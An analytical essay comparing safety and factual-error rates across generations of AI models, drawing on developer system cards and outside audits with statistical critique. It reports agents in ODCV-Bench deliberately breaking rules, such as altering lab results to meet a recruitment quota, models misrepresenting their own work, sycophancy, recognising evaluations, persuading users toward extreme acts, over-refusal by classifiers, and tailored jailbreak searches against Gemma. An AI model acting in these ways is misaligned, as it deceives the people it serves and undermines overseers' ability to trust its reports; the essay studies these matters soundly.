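The failure rate on harmful requests rose by about three-quarters between generations on the API but hardly changed on claude.ai. Adding the system prompt to Fable 5.1 cut its failures by a factor of eleven, a bigger effect than the change of model. People who use Claude through another company's product may not get this protection, because that company writes its own system prompt.

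Fable 5.1 also did worse on the API than Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before it, and most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 would decline the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it refused to name a dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and a public health worker might well consider some of them good, but Anthropic grades strictly so that it can see more kinds of failure.

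The differences in the longer conversations are too small to interpret. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards, so their API scores are in effect two measurements of one model. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 failed in 42% of conversations and Mythos 5 in 46%, a larger gap than the two points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

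The near-zero refusal rates also leave out much of what users experience. The finished version of Fable 5 has classifiers that block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks and pass them to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in one outside test of long tasks, after flagging science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic's 0.01% figure was correct for the model without these classifiers, tested on Anthropic's own harmless requests.

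Anthropic has since loosened these blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer of them than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The model itself may have become slightly less strict, since Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes noticeable slippage on some of Anthropic's measures of harmlessness. He isn't worried, because most rates remain very good and he suspects that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong.

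Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

Google also reported in its 2025 documentation that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated tests of policy violations, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. Google attributed part of the decline to false positives from the grader. It published only the changes, not the underlying violation rates, so outsiders can't tell how common violations were in either model.

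### Factual errors

OpenAI reported in its technical report that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy, and on its launch page that GPT-4 scored 40% higher. If both figures refer to the same average, GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, and the failure rate fell by 36%.

The clearest setback came in April 2025 with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's system card reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older model o1 had answered 16% of them wrong, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. But o3 also answered more correctly, 59% compared with o1's 47%. If the models declined to answer the remaining questions, the share they declined fell from 37% for o1 to 8% for o3. OpenAI attributed the results to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false.

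This table shows how error rates changed between successive models. The rows for ChatGPT prompts cover typical user requests answered with web search.

| Old model | New model | Test and measure | Old rate | New rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Internal factuality tests, failures (calculated) | 52.5% | 33.5% | −19 |
| o1 | o3 | PersonQA, wrong answers | 16% | 33% | +17 |
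| GPT-4o | GPT-5 (fast) | ChatGPT prompts, false claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | −3.3 |
| o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | ChatGPT prompts, false claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | −8.2 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 (fast) | ChatGPT prompts, answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | −9.0 |
| o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | ChatGPT prompts, answers with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 (fast) | SimpleQA without search, wrong answers | 52% | 47% | −5 |
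| o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | SimpleQA without search, wrong answers | 46% | 40% | −6 |
| o4-mini | GPT-5 Thinking mini | SimpleQA without search, wrong answers | 75% | 26% | −49 |
| GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | SimpleQA, wrong answers | 49% | 52% | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified, not answered correctly | 45.5% | 27.9% | −17.6 |

A model with web access checked each claim in the answers to ChatGPT prompts. People agreed with it 75% of the time, and OpenAI found that when they disagreed, the model was usually better at finding real errors. The disagreement is much less of a concern for the comparison with o3, where answers with a major error fell by 78%, than it would be for a gap of a few percent.

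When OpenAI asked for biographies and other long factual answers, GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without web search. On SimpleQA, it gave only 13% fewer wrong answers than o3. The long answers improved even without search, so search doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that each SimpleQA question is about a single obscure fact, and a model that doesn't know it can only guess or decline to answer.

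GPT-5 Thinking's accuracy was only one point higher than o3's, and it abstained on about 5% of questions, while o3 almost never abstained. The change was much larger between the smaller models. GPT-5 Thinking mini answered 22% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than o4-mini, but abstained on about half of the questions where o4-mini had guessed. It gave fewer false answers without giving more correct ones, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing.

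The October update to GPT-5 reduced harmful outputs in most categories but slightly raised factual errors. On SimpleQA, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and wrong ones rose from 49% to 52%. The test has more than 4,000 questions, so the standard error of each difference is about one point, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the changes. GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4o, had the same scores in the August card as the October version. If OpenAI ran the test in the same way both times, the October version lost GPT-5's small advantage over GPT-4o on this test.

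Developers have also reduced models' false claims about their own work. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. When later asked about images that OpenAI had removed, GPT-5 Thinking answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. When OpenAI disabled the models' browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%. These tests closely resemble the training, so the gains may be smaller in unfamiliar situations. The trend continued with Astra. OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra did when both used the highest reasoning setting.

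OpenAI measured sycophancy in both a test and live use, and the results agreed. On a fixed set of conversations, the fast GPT-5 model's average sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had used a similar score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 might have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic. The live result makes that less likely, unless the grader used in the trials missed the same kinds of sycophancy as the one used in training.

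For its 2026 models, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. OpenAI found that Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in these conversations and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. As with the mental health tests, selecting conversations this way biases the comparison against older models. If GPT-5.5 makes a particular mistake in one of every five attempts and a user flags it, a new model that makes just as many mistakes, but different ones, would almost never repeat it. The total number of errors is therefore a fairer measure than the number of repeated ones, though using flagged conversations still somewhat favours the newer model.

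The choice of older model affects the comparison even more. In July, Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 was slight. In August, OpenAI reported that the updated Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts, one of them again made up of flagged conversations. The update may have helped, but much of the difference probably comes from comparing Sol with a faster, weaker model. Still, the 60% figure describes the change for people whose default model had been GPT-5.5 Instant.

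Claude's recent record is also mixed. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. It acknowledges that Mythos 5.1, when answering from memory, abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, the same pattern as o3 but on a smaller scale. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false if a system prompt asked for it and the harm seemed low.

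Outside results on AA-Omniscience show the same tension between knowing more answers and declining to guess. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and the highest Omniscience Index of all the models tested, but ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one. These scores combine two models, because Artificial Analysis counted the answers that the older Opus 4.8 gave when Fable's safeguards blocked a question.

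### Why the figures don't form one series

These gains can't be multiplied into a total drop of 86%, because they compare different models on different tests. GPT-5 Thinking made 65% fewer false claims than o3. The 60% reduction in errors comes from comparing Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, on prompts that OpenAI had picked for being error-prone.

OpenAI has also replaced its main test of harmful outputs. By the time of GPT-5, its recent models were scoring close to the maximum on the standard set of disallowed requests, so it moved to Production Benchmarks, a set of longer conversations that resemble difficult real ones. OpenAI designed the new test to be harder, so failure rates rose even though the models had not become worse. Since then, it has merged the categories for hate and harassment and updated its policies and graders. With Astra, it began to count harmful actions as well as harmful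 answers. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

Two system cards can report different results for almost the same model. In the card from GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025, the fast model gave harmful answers to 6.6% of adversarial prompts about non-violent crime. The October card reports 7.4% for the version from 15 August. The 0.8-point difference between these versions, dated eight days apart, is more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the launch card. Within a single card, OpenAI's figures for older models come from their latest versions, which may behave differently from the ones it first released.

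Tests built from current failures can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. If each new model avoids most of its predecessor's mistakes, and the developer then adds new cases that still go wrong, the failure rate can stay the same for years while the models improve. A 5% failure rate in 2026 may therefore represent better behaviour than a 1% rate in 2023. Changes in the test can't explain the uneven results from GPT-5.1 to Sol, because OpenAI ran all five models on the same conversations.

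Favorable results are more credible when developers also publish unfavorable ones, which a company choosing tests only to make its models look good would leave out. OpenAI reported o3's hallucinations and GPT-5.5's worse results on mental health, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was more likely than Fable 5 to help with harmful requests. But outsiders can't check most of the figures because the conversations are private and older models often become unavailable.

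A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI also lists awareness of evaluation among the limits on its evidence that Astra is better behaved. Comparisons on live traffic, like the one for sycophancy, are less affected because the model is answering real users.

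## Outside tests of harmful requests across generations

Outsiders can't rerun most of the tests in a system card, but they can send the same requests to an older and a newer model from the same family and compare how often each behaves badly. Across six such studies from 2025 and 2026, the newer model did worse in 10 of 23 comparisons. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and others depend on what the grader counts as harm.

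### What a nine-point difference can show

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in which it sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-4o gave 52 harmful answers (43%) and GPT-5 gave 63 (53%).

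The difference is 9.2 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.433 \times 0.567}{120} + \frac{0.525 \times 0.475}{120}} \approx 0.064$$

or 6.4 points. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from −3.4 to 21.8 points. On this calculation, GPT-5 could be much worse than GPT-4o on such prompts, or slightly better.

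But the samples weren't independent, because both models answered the same prompts. Prompts that draw a harmful answer from both models, or from neither, don't show which model is safer. A paired test therefore looks only at the prompts where the models differed. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer, *c* the number on which only GPT-4o did, and *n* the total. The 95% interval is then roughly

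$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

The published totals fix *b* − *c* at 11, but many values of *b* and *c* would fit them:

| Both models harmful | Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 prompts | 11 prompts | 0 prompts | 4.0 to 14.3 points |
| 42 prompts | 21 prompts | 10 prompts | 0.2 to 18.1 points |
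| 27 prompts | 36 prompts | 25 prompts | −3.5 to 21.8 points |

The decline would be clear if GPT-5 failed on every prompt that GPT-4o failed on, plus 11 more, but the result would be as uncertain as before if the two models mostly failed on different prompts. To run the paired test, a researcher needs each prompt's result from both models. Several answers per prompt would also help.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o's rate differed by ten points between two tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, about as much as GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in the later test. In the earlier one, for *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers sent GPT-4o 60 prompts on similar themes 20 times each and labelled the answers by hand. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful.

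In the October test, GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, as Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But not every offer to continue is dangerous. In one conversation the group published, GPT-5 gave a plan for an extreme diet, then offered a safer one.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) does have paired results. Its test, ODCV-Bench, gives an AI agent an ordinary job rather than a harmful request, with rules to follow and a target that it can't always meet honestly. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial can reach its quota only by altering lab results. Each of the 40 scenarios comes in two wordings, one that demands the result and one that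 only states the target.

Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, with no model's score counting towards its own result. A median of 3 or more meant that the agent had deliberately broken the rules. Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer models:

| Family | Older → newer | Old rate | New rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
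| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
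| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

To get each interval, the researchers drew 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculated both models' rates on that draw. They did this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the differences. For Grok, treating the runs as independent would have given a wider interval of roughly 8 to 38 points.

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly distinguishable from chance. If no family had really changed, nine intervals would give about 0.5 false alarms on average, so chance alone would not usually produce two. Average severity clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, which suggests some real improvement that the rates are too imprecise to show.

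When Li and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5 to judge its own runs, it rated 14 of its 17 violations as unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to explain most of the misconduct.

### The model and the product

OpenAI responded to the October comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a statement to *The Guardian*, which Landymore quotes. The company said the Center had tested GPT-5 through the API, without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. It also said the results didn't reflect changes from early October, including an updated GPT-5, automatic switching to safer models and parental controls.

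The point about timing is fair. OpenAI's own figures for the October update show large improvements on mental health, so the finding is out of date, but it still applies to the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August.

OpenAI's point about safeguards is weaker. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations with GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app on 16 September 2025, from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Both produced harmful answers. The group reported the 20 worst to OpenAI, so this shows that the app's safeguards could fail, but not how often. Neither of OpenAI's points explains why GPT-5 would do worse than GPT-4o on the same prompts.

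In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a later study from McGill University, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) directly measured the difference between API and app. They ran 420 adversarial conversations across seven systems and counted how many ended with the system giving the harmful content in full. ChatGPT's model did so in 62% of conversations through the API and 38% in the app. Gemini's did so in 62% through the API and 67% in the app, so its app added no visible protection.

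Even the ChatGPT result is hard to attribute to the app's safeguards, because the app and the API used different models. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Haiku, a small Claude model, failed in only 2% of conversations through the API, so a model can resist such attacks without an app's safeguards. A newer Gemini release was no better than the one before it.

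### Attacks written for each generation

Old commercial models often become unavailable, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep testing it. This allowed Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, to compare four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Starting from HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, Mitra used an automated search to generate adversarial prompts tailored to each model, and repeated the search three times per model. A small Llama model graded the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and not a refusal.

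| Measure | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored attacks, harmful answers | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Tailored attacks, any answer but a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| The 400 original requests, harmful answers | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

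Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but Mitra does not claim the difference is statistically significant. With three results per model, even a complete separation between two models would arise by chance 10% of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results equally between two models give one model the three highest.

The 400 original requests also show this pattern, although Mitra argues that fixed lists of prompts would have missed it. Harmful answers to these requests rose from about 21 for Gemma 2 to 45 for Gemma 3. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 2 to 10 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fixed list is arguably better evidence of the decline in safety than the three searches.

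Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall, but it still wrote harmful misinformation in 53% of attacks in that category, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points between runs. A larger Llama model rechecked a small sample and gave the same label to only six of nine misinformation outputs marked harmful, so the true rate may be lower. Still, Gemma 1 and 2 were much less vulnerable to these attacks, which the average across all categories doesn't show.

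Mitra also replayed each model's prompts on the other generations, where they produced harmful answers only 1.4–7.9% of the time. The searches against Gemma 2 had succeeded 19% of the time, but prompts from other generations worked on Gemma 3 only about 5–7% of the time. A tester who reused the Gemma 2 prompts would have found Gemma 3 about three times as safe as Gemma 2, although a fresh search found it nearly twice as vulnerable. GPT-6 Astra had the same kind of advantage when OpenAI tested it with a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

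It isn't clear what went wrong with Gemma 3. It was the first Gemma model to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its safety training. But its training data and methods may have changed too, and the search may find more in a more capable model. The four models also differ in size, so Gemma 4 may have recovered partly because it has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3.

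### What counts as a harmful answer

In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. This overstated the success rate two- to threefold, and 6–16 times on replayed prompts, because many answers discussed the topic without giving anything harmful. Copyright violations, for example, appeared to reach 100% in every generation, but the corrected rates are 16–34%. Mitra corrected the measure in November 2026 and withdrew two claims of statistical significance caused by a programming error. The ranking of the four generations stayed the same.

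Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used people as graders. They tested models that accept both text and images on 726 adversarial prompts, half of them text-only, about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produced any harmful content:

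| Older → newer model | All prompts | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

Harmful requests succeeded more often with the newer GPT and Claude models and less often with the newer versions of Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. Claude remained the safest family. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often. They may have become less careful, or they may have learned to answer more of these requests without doing harm, but their higher success rates suggest that at least some of the extra answers were harmful.

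A change of raters may account for part of the rise. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. If the second group was stricter, every newer model would look worse. That can't explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved, but it could have inflated the increases for GPT and Claude. Having one group rate old and new answers in shuffled order would have avoided this.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for the older models. Text-only prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 4% of the time according to the main text, but 30% according to the appendix. The rate for GPT-5 was 26%, so it was either much worse than GPT-4o on text or slightly better. Overall success rates rose for GPT and Claude with either set of figures, but Qwen's improvement almost disappears with those in the main text.

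Graders also disagree about what a model should do with harmful material supplied by the user. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave models 1,357 harmful texts and asked them to do nine ordinary tasks with each, such as translating or summarising it, which produced 12,213 answers per model. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter that flags text in forbidden categories, labelled 44.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers harmful, 21.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 35.5% of GPT-5.2's. The rate fell from 8.7% for Llama 2 to 4.3% for Llama 3.

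The sample is large enough that chance doesn't explain why GPT-5.2's rate was higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. The increase was concentrated in violence, threats and instructions for self-harm, while the rate for sexual content fell. But a faithful translation of a violent text is also violent, so the filter may flag it whatever the reason for the translation. Chu and colleagues cite a professional code under which translators should refuse material that could harm the public, but a content moderator or a historian may need the same translation. If OpenAI decided after GPT-4 Turbo that models should usually do such translations, the higher rate would reflect that choice rather than a failure of training.

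The Center for Countering Digital Hate's standard raises a similar problem. It counts an answer as harmful if it gives information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or if it presents such behaviour as normal. GPT-5 often put warnings beside this information. Such an answer could fail the Center's test but pass a policy that allows general information, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does. The Center considers that training less effective than the older refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The Center's 120 prompts can't show whether this is true, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in much more than their safety training.

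### Large changes between releases

The most abrupt reversal was in requests to persuade other people to do harm. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested whether models would try to talk a simulated user into extreme acts such as terrorism. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that in August 2025, Claude 4 Opus tried in about 30% of the worst cases.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. The rate of persuasion attempts was near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it rose from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to almost 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate also varied widely between earlier releases of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend.

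Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended heavily on how much the model was set to reason before answering. It was about 90% at the low setting and 25% at the high one, which is no worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35%. Shortening the instructions lowered the rate to 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning setting.

Developers can reduce such failures once they know about them. FAR.AI shared its original findings with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the companies' next models made far fewer attempts. But a developer that has seen a test can train against it, so low scores on the repeated test are weaker evidence of how the models handle other requests.

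Chu and colleagues found smaller increases between versions of a single model. The share of harmful answers was about 4.5 percentage points higher in a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo than in the previous version, and about 2.3 points higher in an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. They suggest a trade-off between safety and ability, because among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, those ranked higher on a public leaderboard also gave more harmful answers. With only three versions, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

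### Why developers report fewer regressions

Small samples explain many of the individual regressions, including the Center's result for GPT-5 and two of the four rises in ODCV-Bench. They don't explain why outsiders find more regressions than developers do, because chance is as likely to make a new model look better as worse.

The choice of tests is a better explanation. Developers train models against the failures they know about, then measure those same failures, as OpenAI did with its October update to GPT-5. Outsiders often test behaviour that developers have given less attention. Kowal and colleagues say that leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many would still try to persuade someone else to commit one.

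Differences in policy probably explain much of the rest. A developer that wants fewer needless refusals will let its model answer more borderline requests, and an outside tester with a stricter standard will record that as a decline in safety. The tests by the Center, Ford and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues don't measure how often the same models refuse harmless requests, so they can't show whether needless refusals fell. Policy is a poor explanation for the rises in ODCV-Bench, where agents broke rules stated in their instructions.

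Publication also exaggerates the contrast, because campaign groups have reason to publicise regressions, while developers usually lead their launch announcements with improvements. Developers are more candid in their technical documents. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, recorded a greater tendency to manipulate than in earlier models.

The age of the models limits what the six studies show about current products, and none of them includes GPT-6 Astra or a Claude Fable model. Age doesn't explain the regressions, though, since each study compared an older model with a newer one. The strongest evidence of a regression in a fairly recent model comes from ODCV-Bench, where GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17 of 80 runs. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra behaved better on some of its own tests, but nobody has published an ODCV-Bench comparison to show whether this problem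 has improved.

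## Outside audits of false claims

NewsGuard has tested chatbots on false news stories since January 2023. At first its analysts only asked chatbots to write such stories, but since 2024 they have also posed as ordinary users asking whether a story is true. The early tests produced the GPT-4 result that seemed to contradict OpenAI's. The later ones cover the period when chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news.

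### One hundred false stories

In January 2023 NewsGuard's analysts asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write about each of 100 false stories from a database of 1,131. It produced news articles, essays and scripts for 80 of them, some after as many as five tries (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, 2023). In March the analysts gave the same prompts to the paid version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4. It wrote about all 100, including the 20 that GPT-3.5 had declined.

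Both models received the same prompts, so their results can be compared prompt by prompt, which wasn't possible with the published totals from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. GPT-4 wrote 20 stories that GPT-3.5 didn't, and it wrote every story that GPT-3.5 wrote. The formula for paired results gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28 percentage points for the rise, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

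GPT-4 also added fewer warnings than GPT-3.5. Arvanitis and colleagues counted disclaimers in 23 of GPT-4's 100 responses and 51 of GPT-3.5's. It isn't clear how many of those 51 were attached to GPT-3.5's 20 refusals rather than to false stories, so GPT-3.5 could have written anywhere from 29 to 49 false stories without a disclaimer, compared with 77 for GPT-4. A disclaimer helps someone reading the answer in the chat window, but it does little to stop a propagandist. Brewster and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's warnings usually came after several paragraphs of falsehoods, where they were easy to delete.

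These results are compatible with OpenAI's 82% figure, which covers all kinds of disallowed content. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test requests ask for a false news story. Suppose also that GPT-3.5 carries out 8 of those and 292 of the rest, while GPT-4 carries out all 10 but only 44 of the rest. The total then falls from 300 to 54, a drop of 82%.

NewsGuard counted any response with false or misleading claims as misinformation, even if the chatbot went on to debunk them. A grader applying a content policy might accept some of those answers.

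Many of the prompts also asked the model to play a role while stating a falsehood, such as by writing an article in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. A novelist or a teacher might make the same request, and a model can treat it as a writing exercise. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused anyway. When the analysts asked for a Soviet-style message claiming that an American laboratory had created HIV, GPT-3.5 replied that the claim was baseless, while GPT-4 wrote the message.

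NewsGuard's claim that GPT-4's stories were more persuasive has less support, because its analysts judged this themselves and didn't test the stories on readers. GPT-4's article calling the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax was about twice as long as GPT-3.5's, and it named a victim and a type of rifle. But only an experiment with readers could show whether such details change anyone's mind.

NewsGuard repeated the test in August 2023 with 100 different stories. GPT-4 wrote 98 of them, according to Brewster and Sadeghi in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard Still Spread Misinformation* (2023). Google's chatbot Bard wrote 80, compared with 76 of an earlier set in April. The repeat makes it unlikely that GPT-4's March result was due to an unlucky choice of stories.

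OpenAI had said in April that user feedback had helped it make GPT-4 more accurate. That may well be true, but this test would hardly detect the improvement because its prompts asked for falsehoods. Brewster and colleagues say they wanted to show how propagandists could use ChatGPT, not what ordinary users would encounter. The rates of 80% and 100% are therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misinformed people who asked it honest questions.

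### When chatbots stopped declining

In July 2024 NewsGuard began a monthly test of ten chatbots, using ten false claims each time. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three prompts for each claim. One asks neutrally about the claim, another assumes it's true, and a third comes from a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. Each round produces 30 answers per chatbot and 300 in all. Analysts sort the answers into debunks, non-responses (which neither repeat nor refute the claim) and misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

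In August 2024 the chatbots gave false answers to 18% of the prompts, debunked the claim in 51%, and did not respond to 31%. In August 2025 they answered every prompt and gave false answers to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), so the share of debunks rose to 65%.

It's fair to call this both a decline and an improvement. A prompt was almost twice as likely to get a false answer, and even among the prompts that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. But people also got correct answers more often. NewsGuard (2025) calculates a broader failure rate that includes non-responses, and this rate fell from 49% to 35%. It attributes the fall entirely to the chatbots answering more often.

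As non-responses fell by 31 points, false answers rose by 17 points and debunks by 14. The change was therefore an improvement only if a debunk does at least 1.2 times as much good as a false answer does harm. If the two count equally, as in the Omniscience Index, the score fell slightly, from 33 to 30. Non-responses also do harm, because someone who asks about a hoax and gets no answer may go on believing it. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, NewsGuard makes the same point and calls the earlier refusals an "illusion of safety".

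August 2024 was an unusually good month, however. NewsGuard's other rounds give a different picture of the year:

| Round | False | Non-response | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
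| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Average of the 2024 rounds | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Average of the 2025 rounds | 29% | 8% | 63% |

Between the two averages, false answers rose by only about two points, while debunks rose by 13. Most of the missing non-responses seem to have become correct answers, which is a much better result than the comparison of one August with the next. Comparing July with July even shows false answers falling, from 30% to 20%. (The averages leave out May 2025, when NewsGuard used only claims from a Russian propaganda network. Most of the 2025 rounds also included an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek.)

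The rates swing so much because each round uses only ten claims. If the 300 answers were independent, chance would typically move the false rate by about 2.5 points from month to month. In 2024 the actual standard deviation was about 8 points. Between September and December of that year the rate rose by 22 points, more than the year-long rise that NewsGuard reported as a near doubling.

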